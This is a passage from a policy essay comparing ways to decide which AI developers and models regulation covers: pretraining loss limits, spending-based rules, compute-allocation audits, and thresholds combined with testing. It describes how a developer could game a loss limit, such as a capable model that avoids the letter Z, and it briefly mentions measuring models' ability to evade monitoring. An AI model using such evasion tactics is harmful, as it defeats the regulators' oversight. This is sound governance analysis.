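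One advantage of loss is that it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations does not. Developers can also track loss throughout pretraining and, as Kaplan acknowledges, use it to forecast how strong a model will be afterwards. They could therefore anticipate when a model will reach a limit and stop training before it does.

Kaplan replied in December with three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes. The first is that loss does not capture progress from RL, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 showed.

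Kaplan also thinks a developer could evade a limit with almost no downside, by changing the training so that measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example, a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in 500 contains that letter, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of about two in a billion. Each of them then has a loss of 20, and together they add 20/500, or 0.04, to the average loss. A model that would otherwise score 0.68 would score about 0.72 and appear well short of the limit.

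His last objection is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into RL, which he thinks is more likely to make a model's behaviour depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could increase the danger it was meant to control. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but OpenAI's own models, o1 and o3, support the first objection well.

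Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one company's model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, for a total of 700. If another company's model divides the passage into 1,400 tokens and has the same total loss, it predicts the passage equally well, but its average is 0.50, far past the limit.

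Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that difference. The companies would still have to measure loss on the same text, which none of them had trained on. Mowshowitz suggests starting more modestly, with each company publishing the trend across its own models and nobody comparing levels between companies.

Pachocki himself raised several of these difficulties. Larsen and colleagues count four in his post: loss is hard to compare between companies, it is only weakly connected to tests that anyone could act on, it misses progress outside pretraining, and the minimum it can reach is unknown. They conclude that a limit on loss would be good but that other ways of slowing development would be better. Kaplan proposes keeping loss and adding three measures: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up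 AI research.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should target companies instead of models. Something like a company's annual spending on AI research and development would determine whether the rules cover it. The rules would then apply to the company's conduct as a whole, including its security and its use of models it never releases.

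Ball had already explained in his newsletter why he doubted that any compute threshold would last. In his view, regulators would have to raise it to spare startups, which would exempt efficient small models. He thought SB 1047 would probably not have covered OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. He still considered compute a reasonable short-term way to identify the models of the four largest companies. He has since joined OpenAI, which such rules would cover.

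A developer-based rule avoids most of the measurement problems described so far. Accountants can audit spending, and a company knows before it starts training whether the rule applies. Spending works better than revenue because a company can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything. The rule still covers the company's models if it develops a more efficient training method or distills a large model into a small one. It would also fit the view of Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, reported by IT之家, that regulation shouldn't focus only on the size of single training runs.

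A rule of this kind would have covered OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face incident regardless of their training compute, but the narrow definition of a critical safety incident could still have excluded what the models did.

The main objection to limiting a compute threshold to large companies is that a small firm can have a dangerous model. Post-training for DeepSeek's R1 cost just under $300,000 in chip time, and a company that starts from another developer's open model can skip pretraining. In the example with ten invented developers, limiting a 10^25 FLOP threshold to large companies left out four models that had passed the fixed level of danger.

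How serious this is depends again on what counts as dangerous. If new dangers nearly always appear first at the richest companies, a developer-based rule covers them, and small firms matter mainly later, as copiers. But if a danger is just as great when a small firm reproduces it, the rule has a permanent gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the experts Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, was sceptical of thresholds based on company size alone and preferred compute combined with other measures.

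SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue test, but this doesn't make compute a better proxy for dangerous capability. A developer must train a model with more than 10^26 operations before its revenue matters, so the revenue test can only narrow the law's coverage. A rule meant to catch dangerous models that the compute threshold misses would apply when a developer met either test.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes measuring how a company divides its compute. The company would log each job's chip-hours and purpose, and auditors would check the published totals. In the paper's illustration, research on new capabilities takes 66% of compute normally and 20% under a slowdown. This measure would count the experiments that training totals leave out, but it would also give companies a reason to mislabel capability research. Dean and Larsen concede that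 their basic method isn't robust enough against cheating, but estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The measure tracks how hard a company is working to advance capabilities, and is weak evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous.

### Combining measures

The most promising combination, which Heim and Koessler defend, is to use compute as a first filter and then test the models above the threshold. The regulator can set the threshold low because it can exempt harmless models after testing them.

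With the ten invented developers in year 3, a threshold of 10^25 selects eight models for testing. If the regulator cares about the frontier, perfect tests pick out A, B and F, with no false positives or misses. If it cares about a fixed level of danger, all eight fail the tests and the only dangerous model missed is I. This combination of threshold and tests does better than any of the single rules. Real tests are less accurate. If they missed one dangerous model in five, the regulator could expect to overlook one or two of those eight as well as I.

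The law also needs some way to reach models like I. Under the EU Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
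- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the European market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it
- the number of registered end-users

This list can cover every source of drift. DeepSeek-R1 would have been an obvious candidate for designation in January 2025. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after its model is designated.

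Designation usually comes late, though, because officials need benchmark results or user numbers, which mostly appear after release. By then, a designation can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Designation can also miss dangerous models because it compares capability with that of the most advanced models. A model that reaches a dangerous level two years after the leaders might not qualify on capability, and would then have to qualify through its impact.

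California is considering a broader approach that would leave the 10^26 threshold unchanged. Under recommendations the Governor announced in November 2026, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and prepare ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input.

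Applying standards to every company would remove the main cause of under-inclusion, since no developer could escape them by training efficiently. Wider incident reporting would identify models by what they do, more accurately than any proxy could, but only after something has gone wrong. The power to cap recursive self-improvement would require measuring how much AI contributes to AI research, which Kaplan wants companies to track.

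*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the Legislature on the recommendations from January. If legislators want stricter duties for some developers than for others, they will again need a measure to decide which developers face them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still lists which companies the rules should cover among the choices California has to make.
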